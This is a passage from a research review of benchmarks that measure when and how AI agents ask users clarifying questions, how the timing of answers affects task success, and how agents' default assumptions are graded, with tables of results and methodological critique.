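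Whether asking too little is worse than asking too much depends on the penalties for wrong guesses and for questions. If a wrong guess loses 10 points, a question loses 1, and Agent B guesses wrong whenever it skips a necessary question, it loses a net 216 points by skipping necessary questions and 24 by asking unnecessary ones. If a wrong guess loses only half a point, none of the questions was worth asking. A test therefore needs tasks that require a question, tasks on which the agent can find or infer the answer, and a penalty for each question.

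Few tests have all three. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that lack information with versions on which the agent should simply act. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets explicit costs. Its agents choose among four suppliers and must pick the cheapest one that can deliver in time, without knowing how long the buyer will wait. The researchers vary the cost of searching for that limit and how often the buyer is available, then compare fixed policies such as "always ask" and "search once, then ask". The comparison can show which policy suits a given set of costs, but not whether an agent would choose that policy unprompted.

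### Ask rates from 0% to 97%

Pu and colleagues measured how often agents asked a simulated user about the details LHAW had removed. The table shows each agent's ask rate and how many percentage points its pass@3 rate changed when it could ask.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31.0 | 48%, +7.1 | Not tested |
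| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26.0 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

The prompt told every agent that the task might be missing critical information, that it should ask the user for any missing details, and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. These rates therefore don't measure how often agents ask unprompted. The same encouragement had very different effects. Sonnet 4.5 asked on most of the office tasks but few of the coding tasks. The benchmarks also used different harnesses, so the type of task may not be the only reason.

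The published rates may also overstate how often agents ask. Pu and colleagues define the ask rate as the share of attempts that include a question, but their other figures fit better with the share of variants on which at least one of three attempts did. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions, an average of 1.11 per attempt that included any. That works out to about 168 of 300 attempts, or 56%, rather than the published 73%.

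Efficiency here is the improvement in score divided by the total number of questions. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions and Sonnet 4.5 asked 186, so GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question compared with Sonnet's 0.17. GPT-5.2 seems to have asked more than it needed to on this benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, it gained only 0.08 points per question but reached 91%, the best result of the four models tested. Sonnet 4.5 hardly asked any questions there and stayed at 79%.

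Gain per question favors agents that seldom ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but it asked only about 20 questions and improved on about four of 85 variants. Some improvements may also be unrelated to asking. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score on the intermediate checks was 7 points higher in the runs where it could have asked.

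Asking helped mostly on tasks that agents could rarely complete without an answer. On MCP-Atlas's outcome-critical variants, average success rose from about 10% to just over 60% when agents could ask. On the benign variants, which agents could already solve, success stayed at 94%. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software tasks, warns that extra questions bring irrelevant or unusable information into the agent's context, which can offset what the agent learns from them.

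GPT-5.2 had only limited success in telling these cases apart. On TheAgentCompany, it asked in 74% of attempts at outcome-critical variants and 58% of attempts at benign ones. When it had to write an explicit plan before acting, it asked more often about the benign variants (88%) than about the outcome-critical ones (77%), though this reversal may be due to chance because there were only 15 benign variants.

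### Faulty questions

Pu and colleagues also had a model judge look for seven kinds of fault in the attempts that included questions, and an attempt could have several. The judge marked an attempt as over-asking if the agent repeated itself, asked for something already in the instructions, or asked at least three questions for little benefit. It marked an attempt as under-asking if the agent started work too soon, asked too few questions for the number of critical gaps, or acted on unchecked assumptions.

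| Model | Poorly formed questions | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 8% | 31% |

The high figures for poorly formed questions come mainly from compound questions, such as "Which file should I use, and what should I call the new one?" Many users would rather answer one message like that than two separate ones, and the simulated user could answer whichever parts it knew. GPT-5.2's 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that its questions were bad.

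The under-asking figures are too low to describe the agents' overall behavior, because they leave out every attempt in which the agent asked nothing. Among attempts with questions, under-asking averaged 48% in those that failed, compared with 26% overall. Pu and colleagues suggest that question quality may explain why agents don't regain their original performance. But the judge's criteria include how much of the missing information the agent recovered, and an agent that recovers less for any reason is more likely to fail.

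### Telling the agent that its user is busy

In another experiment, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions. One version said the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer questions, another said the user was working on other things but available, and a third said the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details. The table shows the results of 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas with each note. The gain is the increase in the average score on intermediate checks over the 39.3% scored without a user.

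| What the note said about the user | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent sensibly asked more questions on outcome-critical variants when the user was waiting (an average of 0.99 per attempt) than on benign variants when the user was busy (0.22).

The agent gained less per question as it asked more. The 124 questions it asked the busy user raised the average score by 16.7 points, or about 40 points per question on the attempt where it was asked. With no note, the agent asked 62 more questions, which added about 32 points each. With a waiting user, it asked a further 80, which added about 9 points each. These figures are rough, because each row comes from separate runs and small differences may be chance.

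Under the value-of-information rule, the last 80 questions were worth asking only if each interruption bothered the user less than losing 9 points of progress on a task would. LHAW doesn't specify how much an interruption bothers the user, so it can't show which of the four agents behaved best. Besides describing the user, one note included the instruction "Do not guess" and another included an instruction to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The experiment therefore partly tests whether Sonnet 4.5 follows instructions about asking.

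### Details that only the user knows

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones more directly. Agents operate a simulated iPhone that belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and receive a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done on it. The 130 tasks leave out some details that the agent can infer from the log and others that only the simulated user knows. When Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of people. In 54 of the tasks, the agent can infer every missing detail from the log.

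Recall is the share of details only the user can provide that the agent asks about. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that bring in a new detail of this kind, so it falls when the agent repeats itself or asks for something it could find in the log. Counting only new details avoids Ask-F1's loophole for repeated questions.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
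|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 44% | 66% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 26% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 26% | 60% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 24% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26% | 21% | 71% | 0.21 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 16% | 75% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 11% | 71% | 0.08 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best recall, but even it asked about only 44.3% of what it needed to know, according to the paper's text. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' requests were also unnecessary. A model judge rated nearly all of the questions specific and answerable, so their wording was not the problem.

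Ning and colleagues read the failed runs of Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Sometimes the agent didn't treat a missing detail as undecided, as when it booked a flight on the dates the app had already filled in. At other times it noticed the gap and guessed. One agent, asked to book a ride "with friends", assumed a group of at most four and ordered a car that was one seat short. In its reasoning, Qwen often considered asking, then argued against it.

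Not asking did less harm than the recall figures suggest. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the details that only the user knew, but met 39% of the criteria that depended on them. Although the two figures are averaged differently, the gap suggests that many of the choices it made without asking were right. Such guesses might succeed even more often in ordinary use, because the test used answers that differed from the apps' defaults where possible.

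Precision can also understate the value of an agent's questions. A request to confirm an inference from the log counts as unnecessary, but a person might welcome that check before a large payment.

The researchers then gave two of the agents a separate phase before the task to find gaps and ask about them. Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85%, and its precision fell from 60% to 42.5%. These rates imply that it made about 230 requests instead of 50, and that roughly 70 of the 180 extra requests were useful. It completed 54% of the tasks correctly instead of 39%, or about 19 more tasks. It therefore made nine or ten extra requests for each additional success, which would be worthwhile when booking a flight but not when ordering lunch. Qwen3.8-27B's recall also rose, from 21% to 69%, while its precision fell from 71% to 61%.

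As agents saw more of the log of their user, Jordan, they asked fewer questions and their precision rose, but they didn't get better at asking for what the log left out. Qwen's recall fell from 34% to 21%. A long history may make an agent confident about matters that the history can't settle.

These results all concern one fictional person, Jordan. Claude Sonnet 5 played Jordan and judged the runs, including its own, but human reviewers agreed with about 95% of its judgments and another model gave similar results.

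### Questions about the wrong things

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks. The models received each task in its original wording and in the words of four simulated users, such as an older adult with little technical experience. GPT-5.6 Terra played the users, who could leave out requirements, add their own, or ask to approve something before the agent acted. Some tasks required finding information, and others required an action such as making a booking. The table shows how often four of the agents asked a question.

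| Model | Information: original wording | Information: user's wording | Action: original wording | Action: user's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.1% | 23.0% | 25.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 27.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 25.0% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of runs on information tasks in the user's wording. GPT-6 Astra asked at almost the same rate when given the original instructions, so its questions had little to do with whether the user had left something out. Agents asked much more about actions, but mostly because users had told them to. They asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review something first, compared with 16% where the user just wanted the job done.

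The nine agents asked 609 questions in total. Of these, 24% addressed a requirement that the user had omitted, 53% addressed one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with the requirements. The 24% is a fair measure of how often agents looked for missing information, but some of the other questions were useful too. If a user says "check the price with me before you send the offer", a question about the price concerns a stated requirement and is what the user wants.

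The simulated users' answers weren't reliable either. Of these answers, 78% added details absent from the original task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original wording, the agent didn't ask and succeeded.

These answers make it hard to interpret an experiment in which Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the users' requests, average task completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On action tasks in their original wording, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five runs changed from success to failure, each after the simulated user invented a constraint and the agent obeyed it. The experiment is good evidence that forcing an agent to ask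 questions can do harm when the answers are unreliable, but weak evidence about what would happen if the answers were accurate.

Better questions could have fixed only part of the problem. Completion was much lower when agents were given the users' wording, but only 17% of the runs that lost points did so entirely because of requirements the user had never mentioned. In most of the others, the agent knew about a requirement and still got it wrong.

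Tang and colleagues found similarly weak targeting in their planning tasks. These tasks include decoy facts, which are worded like the important facts but don't change the best plan. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the decoys.

### Fewer questions can mean more reading

These studies mostly count questions, but questions vary in length. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also measured length and time. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. An assistant based on Qwen3-8B, a small model, could question a simulated user and then had to write a full description. Its score was the share of hidden details that the description recovered.

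The researchers tested the assistant with no questions, with exactly as many questions as hidden details, and with up to twice that many and the option to stop early. When the number of questions is fixed, a difference in scores between two assistants can't come from one asking more often. The researchers also trained versions of the assistant by rewarding them for recovering details. One version trained with a simulated user who always answered, and another trained with a simulated user who could lose patience.

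With a patient user and a fixed number of questions, the original assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, and the version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. When they could choose when to stop, the trained versions generally asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with the fixed number. An assistant can learn to ask good questions and still stop too soon. Training with impatient users didn't help, even when the test user was also impatient.

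Pranav and colleagues then had 76 people describe a photograph and answer up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. Each person used both the original assistant and the one trained with patient users.

| Average per round | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

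The trained assistant's images also came closer to the photographs, as measured by a model that compares images. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more. Whether that is less of a burden depends on the person, and the researchers didn't measure how demanding people found it. The assistant asked a question every turn and the person decided when to stop, so this part of the study doesn't test whether the assistant would stop asking at the right point.

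Length probably explains much of the improvement in simulation too. When assistants could stop early, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and descriptions, the gain was 6 to 17 points, and one of the four comparisons was no longer statistically significant. A benchmark that penalizes every question equally would reward an agent for packing several requests into each one.

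### A common tendency, but no single bias

Most agents ask too little unless something pushes them to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' coding agents rarely asked questions unless prompted to, and every agent in iPrefBench missed more than half of the information that only the user had. *AgentAbstain* cites ClarifyMT-Bench, a test of chatbots in which all ten models also tended to ask too little, increasingly so as conversations grew longer.

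That tendency reverses too easily to be a fixed trait of language models. When encouraged to ask, GPT-5.2 did so on nearly every MCP-Atlas variant. Claude Sonnet 5 missed most of the details that only the user could supply, but when given a phase for questions, it made more unnecessary requests than necessary ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. The harness also matters, since Huang and colleagues' agents asked far more often in one harness than in the other three.

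How often agents ask, and whether that is too much or too little, varies with the model, the task and the harness. Poor choice of questions is a more consistent problem. Agents waste some questions even when they ask rarely, and miss important gaps even when they ask often. Their choices aren't random, since Sonnet 4.5 adjusted to both the task and the user in LHAW, but asking more or fewer questions usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

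## When during a task should an agent ask?

An agent can ask a good question too early or too late. If it asks which group "the team" is before opening anything, the user may have to answer a question that the sent-mail folder would have settled. But an agent that waits until it has written a cover note for the wrong group has to rewrite the note. Pu and colleagues found badly timed questions in LHAW, but they didn't vary the timing to measure its effect.

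Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the LHAW variants and supplied the missing information at different points in the task, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. This measures how much an answer helps at each point, separately from the agent's ability to notice that it needs one.

### Supplying the answer at a chosen point

Gulati and colleagues first ran each agent three times with complete instructions to find out how many actions the task normally took. They then gave it an incomplete version and supplied the missing fact in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. One such message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask questions. For comparison, it also attempted each task with complete instructions and without ever receiving the missing fact. Each agent had three attempts under each of the seven conditions, for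 a total of 6,048 runs. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only.

The researchers expected late answers to be worth less, because by then the agent has acted on a guess. They express this as a limit on the value of an answer at time t:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The agent's commitment, C(t), is the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing information. Suppose knowing the goal from the start would raise success by 40 points. If 75% of the agent's actions so far depended on the goal, an answer now could add at most 10 points. Gulati and colleagues predicted that commitment would grow quickly when the goal is missing, because the goal shapes everything the agent does, and more slowly when an input is missing, because the agent can often find the right file by exploring.

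This limit is better read as a hypothesis than a proven bound. It assumes that an agent can't undo its work, but an agent can rewrite a draft. C(t) is also a share of the actions taken so far, so if the first action depends on the goal, C(t) is already 100% and the formula gives an answer no value, even though nearly the whole task remains. A share of all the work the task requires would make more sense. The researchers didn't measure C(t), so their results test only the general prediction that answers about goals lose value faster than answers about inputs.

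The table shows pass@3 rates. It omits results for missing constraints in TheAgentCompany, where no agent succeeded under any condition. A case is one variant attempted by one model.

| Missing information | Cases | Complete instructions | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 18 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 28 | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
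| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 5 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| TheAgentCompany: goal | 65 | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany: input | 50 | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 21 | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 24 | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
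| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 31 | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 12 | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal restored almost all of the lost performance, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned early that this meant CSV produced it from the start. When they learned halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and when they learned at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. When an input was missing instead, success declined more gradually as the answer came later. For example, agents that didn't know which table held the customer records could usually find it by looking through the database.

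The steep drop for goals is less general than it looks. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% points fall on the same action. The drop is also only five cases, from 14 successes to 9. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 70% point succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 46% if they never learned it. In TheAgentCompany, the timing of answers about goals made no clear difference, but agents seldom succeeded there even with complete instructions.

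### Is a late answer worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues' figures don't support the claim in their abstract that putting off any kind of clarification past the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through the task was better than no answer for all four kinds of information. With a missing constraint, for instance, agents succeeded 68% of the time after a late answer and 56% without one. The best evidence for the claim is for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents succeeded 25% of the time with an answer at 90% and 33% with no answer, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

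A late answer can still harm a particular run. In one budget task, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled the tables they had already made and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

The evidence that early answers help is stronger than the evidence that late answers don't. For each kind of information, the researchers tested how late an answer could come and still give a statistically significant improvement over no answer. They found a significant improvement only for outcome-critical variants with missing goals or constraints, and only when the answer came in the first 30% of the run. With so few cases, the lack of a significant result at later points is weak evidence that later answers are useless.

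The case counts raise further doubts. The table covers only 74 of 144 possible cases on MCP-Atlas, because the researchers dropped any case in which a run failed to complete. On the other benchmarks, the counts exceed the number of possible cases. TheAgentCompany has 30 variants and three models, which allow 90 cases, but the published counts add up to 130. SWE-Bench Pro has 88 cases where 54 are possible. Variants that lack two kinds of information were probably counted under both, although the paper states that each variant counts once.

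The researchers also argue that the effects of timing depend mostly on the task, because the models' results in TheAgentCompany had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87. But these correlations compare success rates on the same variants, so they would be high if the models found the same tasks difficult, whatever the timing.

A separate experiment gives more reason to doubt that late answers are worse than none. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents on 165 web tasks with a message they needed to get the right result. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of tasks without the message, 47% when it came a fifth of the way through, and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 13%, 47% and 42%, respectively. Some of these tasks are easy to correct late. For example, an agent that learns that a route should start somewhere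 else can change the starting point and recalculate.

Asking late can waste actions even when the agent recovers. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions agents took before receiving an answer, including only those that didn't appear in runs with complete instructions. In TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 22% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on waste, since an agent that explores a database may learn something useful.

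### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also let agents choose when to ask questions, and recorded the timing in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany's tasks. The prompt told agents to ask for missing details, as LHAW's did. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and never more than once per session. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models had much higher ask rates on this benchmark in LHAW, though differences in task selection and counting methods may explain part of the gap.

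The researchers' conclusion that no model asks at the best time for any kind of information is too strong. By their own account, an answer about an input is useful until about halfway through a task, and GPT-5.2 asks within that period on average. The 10% window for goals comes from MCP-Atlas, but these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of answers about goals had no clear effect. The averages also combine sessions with different kinds of missing information, so they can't show whether agents asked about goals sooner than about inputs.

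Developers can require an agent to finish asking questions before it starts work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting agents ask at any time, on 100 software projects based on paid freelance jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects when it could ask only before starting and 26% when it could ask at any time. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%, respectively.

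Agents that could ask at any time also did worse when Li and colleagues tested them on what the client wanted. The researchers suggest that these agents confused new answers with their earlier assumptions. The agents may also have asked fewer questions, but the paper doesn't report the number of questions for this comparison. Timing may therefore explain only part of the difference.

The agents asked their questions before coding, but they could inspect the project's files while they asked. This matters because an agent often discovers a blocker only when it examines the material. In the real conversations behind these projects, when requirements missing from the client's first request came up later, an average of 69% of them did so in the first quarter of the conversation. But the timestamps don't show when the freelancers began to write code.

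### Search, ask or do other work

An agent could do other things while it waits for a reply, which a rule such as "ask before starting" doesn't account for. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this mathematically. In each period, an agent can search its records for the missing fact or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to a person who is available only some of the time. Until the person replies, the agent can keep working or searching, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the fact first.

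Let f be the chance that the fact is in the records and a the chance that the person is available in a given period. Each period before the task is finished costs w, each search costs s, sending a question costs n, and each answer costs h. Assume that one search will find the fact if it is there, and that f × h is greater than s, so that a search is worth making even when an answer is on its way. An agent with no other work should ask at once if

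f < (w + a × s) / (n + w + a × h)

and an agent with one unit of other work should ask at once if

f < (w + a × s) / (n + (1 − a) × w + a × h)

The second threshold is higher, so an agent with other work to do can have reason to ask sooner. Searching for the answer would delay that work, but the agent can continue it while waiting for a person to reply.

Suppose an agent is choosing a supplier for a manager who hasn't said how soon the goods must arrive. The time limit may be in the records of earlier orders. Let w, n and h all be 1, let s be 0.1, and let the manager be available half the time. The thresholds are then 42% and 52.5%. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the time limit, the expected losses are as follows.

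| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Supplier costs still to calculate | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work to do, searching first costs 1.1, which covers the search and the period it takes. Half the time the agent finds the limit and is finished. Otherwise, sending a question adds 1, the answer adds 1 and the wait adds an average of 2, so the expected cost is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10.

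Suppose the agent still has to calculate costs and asks at once. The question costs 1, and so does the first period. Half the time the manager is there, and the answer costs another 1 and arrives while the agent does the calculation. If the manager is away, the agent searches in the meantime, and the remaining cost averages 2.1. The expected total is 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 3.55.

The savings are small, but the better choice depends on whether the agent has other work to do. Under the better choice, the manager has to answer 50% of the time if the agent has no other work and 75% of the time if it does. A benchmark that rewards agents for asking less would therefore penalize an agent for making the right choice in the second case. Tests in which the simulated user replies immediately also can't measure the benefit of working while waiting for an answer.

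The model doesn't cover the problem Gulati and colleagues studied, because its agents never act on a guess and so never have to redo anything. It also assumes that answers are always correct and that agents know the probabilities.

When several agents share one person, the best time for an agent to ask also depends on the other agents. In the paper's example, task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing fact itself, while task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task.

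The paper proposes a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as "search once, then ask". In the supplier test with real language-model agents, the policy helped most when the person was seldom available and searches were expensive. It asked 3.0 questions per four tasks, compared with 4.0 when each agent considered only its own task, and reduced costs by 11% on average. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, mostly because of when the person was available.

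## How are an agent's defaults and stated assumptions graded?

An agent that continues without an answer has to adopt a default, and a grader has to decide whether it was a good one. The grader could use any of four criteria: whether the default matches the hidden specification, whether most users would want it, whether the agent states it clearly, and whether it is easy to reverse.

Suppose on October 10 a sales manager tells an agent to "write a sales report for the board" and doesn't say which period to cover. The task's hidden specification is a report on the year to date. Of 100 managers who might send this request, 60 would want the last quarter, 25 the year to date and 15 the last twelve months. Agent A covers the last quarter, says so in the first line and emails the report to the board. Agent B covers the year to date, gives totals without dates and saves the report as a draft.

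| Criterion | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the hidden specification | No | Yes |
| Is what most users would want | Yes | No |
| Is clearly stated | Yes | No |
| Is cheap to reverse | No | Yes |

The first criterion measures only how one guess turned out, so a benchmark that checks nothing else would pass Agent B and fail Agent A. In the value-of-information rule, the second criterion corresponds to p, the chance that a guess is right, and the last two affect L, the loss if it is wrong.

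### One hidden answer

Most tests use the first criterion because the original instruction provides an answer to check against. Some apply it strictly; for example, Huang and colleagues scored agents on compliance with rules the agents had never seen.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) calls a result "task-valid" if it fits the request as written and "user-valid" if it also fits what the user needs. In its example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and six adults. The agent wrongly assumes that all the children live in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door. The price the agent gave is task-valid but not user-valid. The same assumption would have passed if the hidden specification had described a class of local children.

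Grading an agent on an unstated requirement is fairer when the agent can infer it from its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on requirements that users expect but don't state. For example, "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may require an exception for emergency contacts, which an agent could work out from the calendar.

Another remedy is to give the grader more context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) adds follow-up questions and answers to vague requests before anyone judges the responses. The added context could change an evaluation's conclusions. It also made evaluators rely less on surface features and helped reveal biases in the models' default responses. A grader could score the sales report the same way, once for each period a manager might want, and weight each score by how many managers want that period. Agent A's choice of period would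 then score 60% and Agent B's 25%.

### Research reports with missing details

Wen and colleagues built the UNDERSPEC-DR test from the omissions they found in real research questions. It grades long reports against a single complete question. They ran three deep research agents: DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, both small models trained for deep research, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. The questions came from three benchmarks and had 1,922 incomplete variants, each missing the user's preferences, the scope (such as a place or population), the precise terms, or all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each report met the need expressed in the complete question. The table gives average scores out of 100.

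| Benchmark and agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA: DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| ResearchQA: GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ResearchQA: Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench: DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench: GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
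| ScholarQA-Bench: Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench: DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench: GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepResearch Bench: Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Removing everything lowered the score significantly in all nine rows, by 28% to 65%. Removing the scope and blurring the terms each lowered it significantly in seven rows, and removing preferences did in four. The columns cover different sets of questions because not every question states preferences. Only 27 of the ResearchQA questions stated any.

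The last column probably exaggerates how much a typical omission hurts performance. To make those variants, the researchers told a model to remove "all the important details", so some of the questions may be too vague for any default to match the original.

The problem didn't show up in the reports' citations. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to, for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 on two of the benchmarks. When all the removable details were taken out of the question, precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. A report can therefore be about the wrong thing and still be as well sourced as before. The result doesn't show that vague questions cause no extra errors, because the measure ignores claims without citations, and about half of DR Tulu's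 cited documents didn't support its claims even when the question was complete.

Two examples show how much the score depends on the hidden answer. One question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When the name was replaced by "a fungus", DR Tulu said it would interpret "trapping nets" in two ways and covered both. Its score fell from 75 to 25. In another question, "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent". DR Tulu discussed the original materials anyway, along with some alternatives, and its score rose from 59 to 84. The first answer was open about its uncertainty and would have suited some people who typed "a fungus", but the grading assumed one particular species.

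### Do stated assumptions make reports worse?

Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' responses into three classes, adapting a method from Su and Cardie. An agent could ask the user for clarification instead of answering (Ask), acknowledge the ambiguity and answer under a stated assumption (Assume), or answer without any sign of noticing it (Unaware). The table shows the share of responses in each class when all the details were removed.

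| Benchmark and agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA: DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA: GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA: Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench: DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench: GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench: Tongyi-DR | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench: DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
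| DeepResearch Bench: GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench: Tongyi-DR | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

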